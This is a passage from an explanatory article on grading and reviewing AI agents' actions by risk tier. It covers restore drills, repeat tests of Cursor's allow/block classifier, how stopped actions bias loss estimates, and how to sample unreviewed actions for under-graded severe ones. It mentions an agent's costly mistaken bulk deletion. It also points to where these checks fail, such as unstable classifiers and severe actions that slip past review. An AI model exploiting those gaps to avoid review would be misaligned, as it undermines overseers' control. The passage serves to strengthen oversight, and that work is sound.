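Restore drills test the safeguards behind a grade. The bulk deletion discussed earlier was tier 3 because a backup limited the loss to $30,000. Suppose that was $20,000 for four hours of downtime and $10,000 for a day of lost changes. If engineers restore the backup to a separate system and it takes 20 hours, the estimate rises to $110,000, which is still tier 3. If the restore fails altogether, the deletion belongs in tier 4.

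The tests recommended earlier, which run actions on a copy of the system, can also help check the grades. They should include actions from the low tiers, because nobody reviews those. These tests can measure lost records and repair time quite well, but they can't show how many customers would leave or what a regulator would do.

Repeating the grading takes even less work. Cursor, the maker of the coding tool that PocketOS used, ran test cases several times through the classifier that allows or blocks its agent's actions. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the instructions were usually too vague. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but this test finds unstable grades without any data on losses.

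### What stopped actions hide

If a reviewer stops an action, nobody learns what it would have cost. This can make the grades look much better than they are.

Suppose the retailer's agents attempt 100 mistaken actions that the grader put in tier 3, and 20 of them would cost more than the tier's $1 million limit. Large mistakes are easier to notice, so reviewers stop 18 of those 20 but only 40 of the other 80.

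| | Loss above $1 million | Loss within the limit | Exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all 100 had run | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The 42 that ran | 2 | 40 | 4.8% |

The grader misjudged one mistake in five, but the retailer would estimate one in 21 from the losses. That estimate would fall to 2% if the retailer recorded the 58 stopped actions as losses of $0. The retailer should record those losses as unknown, as in the table of ten actions.

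As with IT changes, review can make accurate grades look like false alarms by preventing the losses they warn of. A manager who sees no losses in tier 4 might conclude that its actions are safe enough to run without review.

The retailer can recover some of the missing information. It can count the customers in the file that the agent tried to email, which confirms tier 3 if there are 300. It can run the account deletion on a copy. For reversible tier 2 actions that normally get a review, it could let a random 10% run without one and count each resulting loss ten times. Skipping review would be reckless for tier 4 actions because one loss could end the company.

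Actions that never went to review need checking too, because a severe action that was graded too low may have run correctly and left no trace of the error. In the earlier example of a day's work, the grader missed five severe actions among the 97,907 it didn't send to review. If staff regraded 1,000 of those at random each day, they would find a missed one only about every 20 days. Concentrating on tools that delete data, send messages or move money is more efficient. If those tools accounted for 5% of the unreviewed actions and all five of the missed ones, the same 1,000 checks would find about one a day.
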